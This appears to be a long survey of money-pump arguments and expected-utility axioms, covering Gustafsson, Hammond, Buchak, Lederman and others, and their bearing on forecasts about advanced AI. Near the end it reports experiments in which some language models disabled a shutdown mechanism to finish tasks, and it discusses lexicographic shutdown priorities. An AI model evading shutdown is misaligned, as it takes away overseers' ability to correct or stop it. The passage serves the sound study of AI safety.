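From the start, refusing both offers gives a 20% chance of $4,000, and refusing the first but accepting the second gives a 25% chance of $3,000. The agent prefers to refuse both. But after a winning spin, it prefers the certain $3,000. Suppose it would prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000 even after paying $10 for it.

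A naive agent picks the best plan and refuses to pay. If it wins on the wheel, it makes a new plan and takes the $3,000. It loses no money, but it ends up with the lottery it ranked lower at the start.

A sophisticated agent predicts that it will take the $3,000, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing a 25% chance of $3,000. It therefore pays the $10. The payment only prevents a later offer. Whatever the wheel does, the agent has $10 less than if it had refused both offers, and the trader has risked nothing. This is the pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*, with numbers added.

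A resolute agent refuses to pay and sticks to its plan of refusing the $3,000, so it gets its 20% chance of $4,000 for free.

How the naive agent fares depends on where it starts. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays $3,000 on a winning spin of the wheel, and the trader charges a dollar per swap.

| Agent | Trader asks for $10 to go away | Trader charges $1 per swap, before and after the spin |
|---|---|---|
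| Naive | Pays nothing, but abandons its plan after a win | Swaps to the $4,000 gamble, then back to $3,000 after a win; loses $1 or $2 for nothing |
| Sophisticated | Pays $10 for what it could have had for free | Foresees the second swap, so refuses the first |
| Resolute | Pays nothing and keeps the gamble | Pays $1 for the gamble, which it prefers, and keeps it |

As with cyclic preferences, the pump establishes less than the axiom. It excludes only preferences that reverse when we mix both options with a third, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires a strict preference to stay strict after mixing. An agent that prefers X to Y might have a gap between the mixtures, neither preferring one nor being indifferent. Gustafsson again relies on completeness to rule this out. If the agent is instead indifferent between the mixtures, he replaces X with X⁻, a slightly worse version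 that the agent still prefers to Y. If making a prize worse makes the whole lottery worse, transitivity implies that the agent prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X⁻. This reverses its preference for X⁻ over Y, so the pump applies.

The most famous objection to independence, from the economist Maurice Allais, requires a separate pump. Allais compared four lotteries:

- L1: $1 million for certain.
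- L2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- L3: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- L4: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. These preferences alone don't determine how someone would choose at a later node like the one after the wheel, so they aren't enough for the trader to exploit using the previous tree. In Gustafsson's argument, the agent starts with a coin toss between L2 and L3. The trader offers to leave for a small sum, say $1. If the agent refuses, the trader waits for the toss and then offers to replace L2 with L1, or L3 with L4, for $2. The agent would accept either swap, leaving them with a coin toss between L1 and L4, less $2. But that toss has the same odds as the original one: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Refusing would therefore cost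 the agent $2 without changing the odds, so the agent pays the $1.

### Hammond's argument from consistent planning

Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence without a trader. He considered rules that state which options are acceptable at every choice in every finite decision tree. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote a summary of the paper, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title. Hammond endorsed the summary, which lists the premises that matter here.

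- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same results achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same results in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
- Consistency: at any point in a tree, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite tree that one can build from the possible consequences.

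The wheel example shows how consequentialism and consistency lead to independence. In one tree, the agent spins first and, if it wins, chooses between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. In the other, it chooses between the two tickets before the spin. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so consequentialism requires the agent to end up with the same one in each. The agent picks the 20% chance of $4,000 before the spin, so it must also gamble after a win. But consistency requires it to treat the choice after a win as a fresh one, and then it takes the $3,000. An agent can satisfy both premises only if it ranks the $3,000 against the gamble the same way it ranks the two tickets. If acceptable choices must also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent must maximize expected utility.

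The premises also exclude preferential gaps. An agent with such a gap would accept either the egg or the wedding album if those were the only options, but if it could also have the egg with a dollar, it would accept anything except the egg alone. Consistency therefore allows it to take the egg alone at node 2 of the souring pump, but consequentialism forbids this. Thornley's agent, which remembers what it turned down, avoids the loss by violating consistency. One commenter on the summary objected that, on completeness, the theorem shows only how we can represent an agent's behaviour, not that the agent ought to compare all its options.

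Hammond's theorem is correct, and it derives completeness instead of assuming it. But its premises require more than avoiding losses. The resolute agent at the wheel violates consistency without losing any money. The sophisticated agent violates consequentialism, because it gets a 25% chance of $3,000 if it must choose after the spin and a 20% chance of $4,000 if it can choose before.

### Machina, McClennen and Buchak

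The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the assumption that an agent should treat the rest of a decision tree as a fresh problem. In his view, a risk the agent has already run still matters to its later choices. An agent that reaches the $3,000 after surviving a 75% chance of nothing is in a different position from one simply offered $3,000. After a win, it should prefer X to Y exactly when, before the spin, it preferred pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, where p is the chance of winning and Z is what it would have received after losing. An agent with these preferences wants to gamble both before and after the spin, so it has no reason to pay the trader to switch.

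Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either outright. Independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as each, so she should be indifferent. If her daughter wins the toss, the mother prefers giving her the treat to tossing again. The past toss therefore seems to rightly affect what she prefers now.

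Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "my daughter gets the treat fairly" and "my daughter gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. Once we describe the outcomes in full, her preferences no longer violate independence. Fuller descriptions also remove some apparent cycles. Someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home is then a different outcome in each comparison, so the preferences don't form a cycle.

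If we may always redescribe outcomes in this way, however, no behaviour violates any axiom. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post criticising Gustafsson's book, describes someone who repeatedly pays to move between cities and may simply value the journey. If Omohundro's man who drives round the bay also values the journey, he gets what he pays for. Gustafsson accepts that he needs to limit redescription. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, and he holds that nobody may rationally care, for its own sake, about having been exploited or about keeping to a plan. No theorem establishes this limit, which is a claim about what it is reasonable to want.

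Edward McClennen is the main defender of resolute choice. His agent can grant that it would take the $3,000 if someone offered it unexpectedly. After a win, it gambles because it planned to, and by its initial ranking this plan is better than paying $10 as the sophisticated agent does. Rabinowicz (1995), writing in Swedish on the independence axiom, describes both foresight and resoluteness as ways for an agent that violates independence to avoid making plans it won't carry out.

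The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the preferences themselves. In her theory, two agents can agree on how likely and how good each prize is but give different weight to the chance of doing better than the worst result. A function r turns probabilities into weights. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise is worth r(p)·u(x). For example, utility could be measured in dollars, with r(p) = (p + p²)/2.

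- $3,000 for certain is worth 3,000.
- An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880.
- A 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.15625 × 3,000 = 468.75.
- A 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.12 × 4,000 = 480.

This one rule produces both preferences that conflict with independence. Paying $10 lowers the last value to 470, which is still above 468.75, so a sophisticated agent that follows the rule pays the trader.

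Buchak and several other writers deny that such a payment shows anything wrong. When the agent pays, it can't make its later self refuse the $3,000, so the 20% chance of $4,000 without the fee isn't available to it. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes those preferences because they put the better plan out of reach.

Johanna Thoma raises a related objection. Backward induction makes sense if an agent does well by satisfying, at each moment, its current preferences over the options still open. Criticizing the agent for missing a better plan makes sense if it does well by satisfying its initial preferences over the options open at the start. She argues that neither standard supports both the backward induction and the criticism, and that the two standards conflict at the later node for someone who violates independence. Gustafsson sees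 no problem in adopting both, because they never conflict for an expected utility maximizer. He is right that they don't, but this won't persuade a defender of risk-sensitive preferences, who has no reason to accept both standards.

### Gustafsson against resolute choice

A resolute agent avoids exploitation by every money pump in this section, so Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing that resoluteness is either irrational or doesn't help. He asks how the agent keeps to its plan.

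The agent might keep to its plan even though it now prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that keeping to the plan is still worthwhile, since the agent is better off than if it had never adopted it. At the wheel, it has an 80% chance of $4,000 and has saved $10. Gustafsson replies that after a win, the agent is choosing between the plan and $3,000, and it prefers the $3,000. Having paid the $10 is no longer the alternative.

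Or the agent might change its preferences to fit the plan. Then, in Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", since the agent has had to give up the preferences that somebody wanted to defend. A plan might instead take away the agent's ability to deviate, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson regards tying oneself down as a further option that the original tree doesn't contain. If we add that option with a high enough cost, the agent will prefer to pay the trader.

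The agent might also value steadfastness for its own sake. Gustafsson says that a second-order wish to be steadfast is part of the agent's overall preferences, and that an agent has no reason to care about an old plan once the reasons for making it are gone.

Gustafsson is less critical of a policy from Rabinowicz, under which the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This policy never requires the agent to choose against a preference. Gustafsson concedes that it would block his pump for completeness if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational in deviating when preferences allow either course. The policy gives no protection against the pump against cyclic preferences or in the wheel case, because in both the agent prefers to deviate.

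An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses without ever choosing against those preferences. The agent at the wheel, which violates independence, can avoid them only if it overrides its preference for the certain $3,000 after a win, changes that preference, or lacks the power to act on it. It does at least have a best plan to keep to. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no best plan, because whichever plan it considers, it prefers another. It therefore needs an extra rule before it can be resolute.

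As with Thornley's policy, the forecast about advanced AI depends on whether a machine could keep to its plans, not on whether doing so is rational. Gustafsson's most relevant objection is therefore that committing to a plan can require a sacrifice. A machine may find that sacrifice too great, but one built to keep to its plans doesn't have to make it when the trader arrives. Rabinowicz held in 2000 that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but that rationality doesn't require resoluteness because it applies to actions one at a time. He also used his own pump to question whether being exploitable proves irrationality at all.

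### What each pump assumes

The money pumps against cyclic preferences and violations of independence share several principles with Gustafsson's argument for completeness: backward induction, Separability (what is rational now doesn't depend on the past), Unexploitability (one must not knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free), and the rule that preferences are irrational if they force a mistake in even one possible situation. They also assume that a strictly preferred option would still be preferred if it were made slightly worse, and that the sequence of offers could occur.

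Some conclusions need more.

| Conclusion | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| Strict preferences never run in a circle | None |
| Suzumura consistency | Either a small cost breaks every tie, or a bet that is better in one state and no worse in any is better |
| Transitivity | Completeness, and one of the two assumptions in the row above |
| Mixing never reverses a strict preference | None |
| Independence | Completeness and transitivity, and making a prize worse makes the lottery worse |
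| No Allais preferences | The same odds at a lower cost are better |

Buchak accepts the assumption about odds and costs in the last row, so she can't answer the pump against Allais preferences by denying it. She and the other critics have to reject one of the shared principles. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability, on the grounds that in some decision problems an agent does best by following the policy it would have chosen before learning where in the tree it was. Machina and McClennen also reject separability.

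Unexploitability covers payments but not missed gains. Gustafsson leaves out missed gains because even an agent with ordinary preferences for money cannot always avoid missing a sure gain. Suppose a trader offers you a little more money at every step of an infinite series. If you ever stop, you keep what you have gained, but if you never do, you must return it all and pay a penny. You can avoid paying the penny by stopping, but wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. A coherence theorem that counted missed gains as dominated strategies would therefore have to exclude infinite trees, or expected utility maximizers would fail its test too.

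## What replaces expected utility when completeness or continuity is dropped?

An agent can violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms and never pursue a dominated strategy. Such an agent is a second counterexample, alongside the agent with preferential gaps, to the claim that coherence theorems show agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. An ordered list of utility functions can still represent preferences that violate only continuity, and a set of utility functions can represent preferences that violate only completeness, if they satisfy a suitable version of continuity.

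### An agent that puts survival first

Suppose an agent always takes the option with the lowest chance of death and considers money only to break ties. For a lottery X, let d(X) be the chance of death and m(X) the expected amount of money, with death counted as $0. The agent prefers X to Y if d(X) < d(Y), or if d(X) = d(Y) and m(X) > m(Y).

This agent violates continuity, because it prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death but won't accept any chance of death to get $2 instead of $1. It satisfies the other three axioms.

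- Completeness: every lottery has one value of d and one of m, and the agent can rank any two such pairs, ties included.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then d(X) ≤ d(Y) ≤ d(Z). If either inequality is strict, X is better than Z. If neither is, then m(X) ≥ m(Y) ≥ m(Z), so X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: d(pX + (1−p)Z) = p·d(X) + (1−p)·d(Z), and the same holds for m. Mixing X and Y with Z therefore multiplies the differences between them by p, which doesn't change their order.

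No utility function u represents these preferences. It would need u($2) > u($1) > u(death). But p·u($2) + (1−p)·u(death) approaches u($2) as p approaches 1, so it exceeds u($1) for some p below 1, and the agent would have to accept a 1−p risk of death for the extra dollar.

Now put the agent in a finite decision tree in which it knows the probabilities and every branch has some chance of occurring.

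1. Each plan results in a lottery. There are finitely many plans and the agent's ranking is complete and transitive, so at least one plan is best.
2. The agent never prefers to abandon a best plan. Suppose it reaches a node that had probability p, where the plan leads to X, and it now prefers an available Y. Let Z be what the plan leads to elsewhere. By independence, the agent preferred pY + (1−p)Z to pX + (1−p)Z at the start, so the plan was not best.
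3. Mixing preserves indifference too, so an agent that works backwards and picks a best option at every node also ends up with a best plan.
4. A best plan is not dominated. If another plan were better on survival or expected money and no worse on the other, the agent would prefer it. The same is true if we compare plans state by state. A plan that is at least as good in every state cannot have a higher chance of death. If the chances are equal, both plans lead to death in the same states, and money decides between them.

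Gustafsson notes that a similar agent also cannot be pumped to a sure loss, in a footnote that credits an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk. Under the ranking he calls Stochastic Leximin, this agent first compares how likely two lotteries are to produce the worst outcome, then the second worst, and so on. (The printed definition favours the lottery with the greater chance of the worst outcome, which must be a slip, because it would rank a certain loss above a certain gain.) He notes that the ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity.

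This is a better counterexample than Thornley's in one respect: the agent doesn't need to consult its past choices or keep to a plan, and Gustafsson says rationality requires neither. It can make a new plan at every node, considering only what lies ahead, and still not lose.

### What Gustafsson claims for continuity

Gustafsson therefore makes a weaker claim for continuity than for the other axioms. Given the other three, continuity can be violated in only two ways, and he describes a money pump for each.

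In the first pump, the agent holds a ticket that pays $100 but carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death. A trader offers to remove the risk for $50. An agent that puts survival first accepts, and it would pay the same $50 if the risk were a thousand times smaller. In the second pump, an agent that values any chance of immortality above every sum of money will pay $50 for a one-in-a-billion chance of it, or for a chance a thousand times smaller.

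The trader almost always keeps the $50 without changing the result. But the loss is not certain, because the trader sometimes has to deliver what the agent paid for. To call the payment irrational, Gustafsson needs a new principle, Limit Unexploitability. It forbids paying a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be what you would have had anyway, minus the payment. He asks whether this is as plausible as the rule against paying for what you could keep for free, and answers "Maybe not", though he still finds it compelling.

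One objection is that the agent may prefer life to death by an infinite amount. Gustafsson replies that it would then pay any finite sum for any reduction in the risk of death, which seems fanatical. But he concedes that an infinite difference may justify such behaviour. He says his argument is compelling if the agent's preferences contain no rationally permissible infinite differences.

Even if we accept Limit Unexploitability, we don't get a coherence theorem. Someone who pays $50 to remove a risk of death has less money but a better chance of survival, so paying isn't a dominated strategy.

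### Ordered lists of utilities

In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what preferences look like without continuity. If there are finitely many outcomes, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a list of utility functions u₁, u₂, …, uₖ, applied in order, represents them. The agent compares two lotteries by expected u₁. If the lotteries tie, it compares them by expected u₂, and so on. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

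Benja Fallenstein gives a way to construct the first function in *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"*.

1. Take a best outcome and a worst one. For every outcome o there is a threshold t: the agent prefers a mixture of best and worst to o if the chance of the best is above t, and prefers o if the chance is below t. Let u₁(o) = t.
2. Call X much better than Y if the agent would still prefer X after any sufficiently small change to the probabilities in both lotteries.
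3. Fallenstein proves that X is much better than Y if and only if X has higher expected u₁.
4. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, the lotteries that tie with a given one form a set of lower dimension. Repeating the construction within these sets gives u₂, and later functions if ties remain.

Suppose the agent that puts survival first faces three outcomes, which are death, $1 and $2. Any mixture of $2 and death is worse than $1, however small the chance of death, so the threshold for $1 is 1. The first function therefore assigns 0 to death and 1 to both sums of money. The lotteries over these outcomes form a triangle, and those with the same chance of death form a line across it. The agent takes money into account only when comparing lotteries on the same line.

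In practice, two options rarely give an agent exactly the same chance of survival, since almost anything it does changes its chance of death a little. An agent that puts survival first would therefore behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximizer that cares only about survival. Such an agent is a counterexample to the claim that a coherence theorem exists, but it does little to weaken the forecast about how advanced AI will behave.

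We could try to give money more influence by having the agent ignore small differences in risk. But this can create cycles. Suppose the agent ignores any difference below one in a million, and consider three options:

- A: $1 with no risk of death.
- B: $2 with a risk of 0.6 in a million.
- C: $3 with a risk of 1.2 in a million.

The agent prefers B to A because B pays more and the difference in risk is too small to count. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between those two is large enough to count. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent is vulnerable to the money pumps that exploit such cycles.

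### Sets of utility functions

An agent that gives up completeness instead can be described by several utility functions at once. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences which satisfy the other standard axioms have a set U of utility functions such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o) for every u in U

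The agent has a preferential gap between two options when two functions in U rank them in opposite ways. The theorem holds for infinitely many outcomes if they form a compact metric space, such as the sums of money from $0 to $100.

Its continuity condition requires that if Xₙ ≿ Yₙ for every n, and the lotteries Xₙ and Yₙ converge to X and Y, then X ≿ Y. This differs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, which an agent with gaps in its preferences can easily violate. A weaker condition applies only to mixtures: the probabilities p for which pX + (1−p)Y ≿ Z must form a closed set, and so must those for which Z ≿ pX + (1−p)Y. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that this weaker condition is enough when the space of options has countable dimension, but not always when it has uncountable dimension.

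For finitely many outcomes, the proof uses the same geometry as the complete class theorem.

1. By independence, whether X ≿ Y depends only on the vector X − Y, which lists the differences in the outcomes' probabilities.
2. The vectors that count as improvements form a convex cone. You can rescale an improvement, by independence, and add two improvements, by transitivity.
3. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.
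4. A closed convex cone is the intersection of half-spaces. The vector perpendicular to each half-space's boundary has one number for every outcome, so it is a utility function. X − Y lies in the cone exactly when X has at least as much expected utility as Y on every one of these functions.

If preferences are complete, and the agent isn't indifferent between everything, the cone is itself a half-space, so one utility function is enough.

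Suppose two functions represent an agent's preferences over the Fabergé egg, the wedding album and a painting. An extra dollar adds 1 to both functions.

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 4 |
| Egg with a dollar | 11 | 5 |
| Album | 4 | 10 |
| Painting | 6 | 6 |
| Fair coin toss between egg and album | 7 | 7 |

This agent has the same gaps as before between the album and each version of the egg. It also has gaps between the painting and the egg, and between the painting and the album. An agent following Thornley's Caprice Rule would use these functions to compare sequences of trades.

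The set U is unique only in a limited sense. For example, adding the average of the two functions to U leaves the preferences unchanged, because the average never reverses a ranking on which both functions agree.

In 1962, Robert Aumann proved that, under similar axioms, there is a single utility function that gives X more expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X, and the same whenever it is indifferent. The average is one such function, but a higher average doesn't always mean that the agent has a preference. The egg with a dollar gets 8 and the album 7, although the agent has a gap between them, so the average alone is not enough to work out where the gaps are. But an agent that maximized the average would never choose against the original preferences, which is one reason why a single utility function can often account for what an agent with gaps does.

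### Sets of probabilities

The results so far apply to agents who know the probabilities. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) considers agents that may lack settled probabilities as well as settled utilities. Without completeness, the usual axioms guarantee only that the set representing such an agent's preferences contains at least one pair of a probability function and a utility function. Other members of the set may value the same prize differently in different states of the world.

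Suppose, for example, that an agent prefers one option to another only when two advisers both do. The advisers rate prizes on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The first gives rain a probability of 0.2 and rates one prize at 0.2. The second gives rain a probability of 0.8 and rates the same prize at 0.8. Averaging their expected utilities gives a third ranking of options, which agrees with the advisers whenever they agree with each other. On this average, rain has a probability of 0.5, and getting the prize if it rains contributes (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8)/2 = 0.34 to expected utility. The prize is therefore worth 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 if it rains. The same calculation gives 0.32 for dry weather, so no single utility for the prize fits both cases.

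Nau strengthens the axiom that preferences between prizes don't depend on the state, which yields a representation by pairs alone. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, has to add a similar condition in a version of the theory where the results of acts are quantum measurements.

### Negative Dominance

In the table above, the agent prefers the coin toss to the painting, since 7 exceeds 6 on both functions. Yet the toss will give it either the egg or the album, and it prefers neither to the painting. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that this is a serious drawback of combining incomplete preferences with independence.

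The agent violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023): if you prefer lottery X to lottery Y, you prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. For complete preferences, this only rules out preferring X to Y when every outcome of Y is at least as good as every outcome of X, and hardly anyone disputes that. Lederman thinks the principle is just as plausible for incomplete preferences, since "the consumer will not take the lottery home with them" but only one of its outcomes.

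*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents the conflict through Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. Each additional marble is worth as much to her as the previous one, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk. Let (4, −2) stand for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. Mira has a preferential gap between (4, −2) and what she has now, (0, 0), and another between (−2, 4) and (0, 0). Someone offers her a fair coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4).

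On average, the toss gains her one marble and one matchstick. Lederman doesn't consider this a good enough reason to prefer it, because the average ignores which gains and losses occur together. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average. But independence leads to the same preference through an argument that averages only one kind of good at a time.

1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and a fair toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0), because only matchsticks are at stake and she gains none on average. The same is true of a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
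2. By independence, she is also indifferent between (0, 0) and a roll of a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both changes are improvements, so she prefers the new die roll to (0, 0).
4. The new roll is a fair toss between two smaller gambles. One gives (4, 0) or (4, −4), which she values the same as (4, −2). The other gives (0, 4) or (−4, 4), which she values the same as (−2, 4).
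5. By independence, the new roll is exactly as good as the original coin toss, so she must prefer the toss to (0, 0).

Mira must therefore violate Negative Dominance or give up independence. The conflict depends on a pattern in her preference gaps, where neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) is better than what she has, but (1, 1), halfway between them, is. Lederman argues that this pattern is hard to avoid for anyone who treats marbles and matchsticks alike. He also constructs a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and a weaker form of independence, and proves it consistent.

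An agent that adopts this theory is not necessarily vulnerable to the money pump for independence, because that pump requires a reversed preference. Mira may violate independence only by lacking a preference where the axiom requires one.

Tomi Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. In their example, you choose between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between two other jobs, one with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value both money and holidays linearly, you would presumably prefer the first job to the toss, even if you don't prefer it to either job the toss could give you. Francis and Gustafsson argue that a preference between gambles should rest on the considerations that favour the outcomes, such as pay and holidays, which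 still count when they don't settle which outcome is better overall.

This seems right for an agent whose gaps come from having several aims. Violating Negative Dominance doesn't make such an agent pursue a dominated strategy either. The agent in the table would pay 50 cents to swap the painting for the coin toss. If it gets the egg, it has paid for something it doesn't prefer to the painting, but the egg less 50 cents isn't worse than the painting. A trader could then profit by offering the painting back in exchange for the egg. Thornley's policy forbids that swap, which would leave the agent with the painting and 50 cents less than it started with.

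### Stochastic dominance

Francis and Gustafsson use the same reasoning to defend stochastic dominance. This principle requires you to prefer X to Y if, for every outcome, X is at least as likely as Y to give you something at least as good, and for some outcome X is more likely to do so. For example, a coin toss that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails stochastically dominates one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though it pays less on tails.

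The principle becomes controversial in cases of opaque sweetening, like the closed boxes with the egg and the album. Since you know you would have no preference if you could see inside, it may seem permissible to have none now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we cannot always adopt the attitudes our better-informed selves would have. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two boxes contains an extra dollar. You know you wouldn't be indifferent if you saw inside, but you should be indifferent now.

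They also give a positive argument from three premises. The first is that preferences are transitive. The second, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, is that the choice between two gambles depends only on the states in which they differ. The third is that the choice between gambles whose outcomes you can compare should depend only on probabilities.

An agent with a set of utility functions satisfies stochastic dominance without further assumptions. In the example, a toss between the egg and the album is worth 7 on both functions, and adding a dollar to both prizes raises its value to 8 on both. Lederman's alternative theory also satisfies stochastic dominance, so the principle doesn't settle the dispute over Negative Dominance.

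### Dropping both axioms for AI

An agent can also give up both completeness and continuity. We could describe it by several ordered lists of utilities, with one option at least as good as another only if every list ranks it at least as high. Its preferences would still satisfy transitivity and independence. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that safe AI systems need to handle preferences that are neither complete nor continuous.

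Benavoli and his co-authors base their case against completeness on the people an AI system learns from. Developers often train language models on human judgements in which a rater must pick the better of two answers. A rater who cannot compare the answers may pick differently on different days, and a system that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. A system that considers people irrational and is too certain about what they want has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and his co-authors prove that, in their model, a system always accepts supervision by a fully rational human, but accepts supervision by a less rational one only if it represents its own uncertainty about the human's utility function. They conclude that raters should be able to report that two answers are incomparable.

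They argue against continuity because, if obeying a shutdown instruction has some finite value, completing a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. They propose an ordered list of priorities with the shutdown instruction first, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for evading shutdown.

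This proposal has the problem that Gustafsson calls fanaticism. If the system first compares actions by their chance of leading it to evade shutdown, it will give up any amount of useful work to reduce that chance slightly, and the task will matter only when two actions tie exactly. Ignoring small differences in that chance would make the system more useful, but could give it cyclic preferences. The proposal is more practical if the first item on the list is a yes-or-no property of the action itself, such as whether it disobeys an explicit instruction, because many actions will then tie and the system can choose between them by how well they accomplish the task.

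## Does calling an agent an expected utility maximizer say anything about its behaviour?

Calling an agent an expected utility maximizer tells us something about its behaviour only if we restrict what its utility can depend on. If utility can depend on everything that has happened, including the agent's own past actions, every possible pattern of behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. This is no longer true if utility depends only on the state of the world at some later time.

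### Every policy maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in 2018. A history is a record of everything an agent has observed and done so far, and a policy here picks an action after every possible history. Take any policy and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Now add up U over all the steps. The policy scores 1 at every step, so no other policy can score more.

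One commenter pointed out that the proof needs fixing when an agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the policy stops after three steps and so scores 3. An agent that departs from it at the third step and then follows it for ten more steps scores 2 + 0 + 10 = 12. To prevent this, we can set U to 0 at every step from the first departure onwards.

Shah's examples include a robot that just twitches, which we can imagine as motors wired to a random number generator. It counts as an expected utility maximizer, and if it breaks down, we can say that its utility function favoured breaking down at that moment. But unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it won't resist being switched off or try to acquire resources. So an expected utility maximizer need not behave in the ways that worried Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

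A utility function is normally useful because it is much shorter than a list of choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but ten numbers are enough to rank them all, and they also predict the agent's choices among infinitely many lotteries. Shah's function U doesn't have this advantage, because it is the policy written in another notation. We can't write it down until we know what the agent will do.

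The same freedom dissolves money pumps. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, an agent with cyclic preferences holds A and pays a penny at the first of three offers, although it could have kept A by refusing them all. Suppose it values whole histories as follows:

- Taking A⁻ at once: 3
- Taking B after refusing A⁻: 2
- Taking C after refusing A⁻ and B: 1
- Keeping A after refusing everything: 0

With these values, the agent makes the same choice at every node, but it has no cyclic preferences and gets the result it likes best. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares such an agent to an airline passenger who pays for a trip without feeling exploited.

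Shah doesn't deny that people are likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, but he argues that this is a prediction about what people will build, which theorems about expected utility don't establish. One critic of his essay replied that the coherence arguments were only meant to show that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. That may be what Yudkowsky intended, but then we need a separate reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals, such as the way developers train them.

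### How finely to describe outcomes

Philosophers discussed this problem long before the debate about AI. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, used it against a view inspired by David Hume, on which reason can criticize a combination of preferences as inconsistent but not any single preference. The traveller described earlier prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, but treats staying home as a different outcome in each comparison. If we can always draw such distinctions, transitivity doesn't rule anything out.

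John Broome suggested two ways to limit them:

- Count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Allow any distinction, but require indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way.

Gustafsson's rule for when two outcomes are the same closely resembles the first of these limits. Both limits imply that some preferences are irrational on their own, which is why Broome thought his opponents couldn't accept either.

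The philosopher James Dreier proposed a test that appeals only to the agent's other preferences. We ask the traveller to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying home, with staying home treated as if Rome had been the alternative. Nobody can face this choice in practice, but if the traveller would stay home, the distinction matters to them and the apparent cycle is acceptable.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) gives a counterexample. A second traveller makes the same three choices for a different reason. Visiting Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed home. She would still rather go mountaineering than stay home, whatever the alternative was, so she fails Dreier's test, yet her choices seem just as reasonable as the first traveller's.

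Hadrien Mamou answers that decision theory takes for granted a description that includes everything the agent cares about. The axioms test preferences relative to that description, and choosing the description is a separate task. He illustrates this with an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but they prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to 400 certain deaths. These choices are inconsistent only if being saved and not dying are the same outcome to them.

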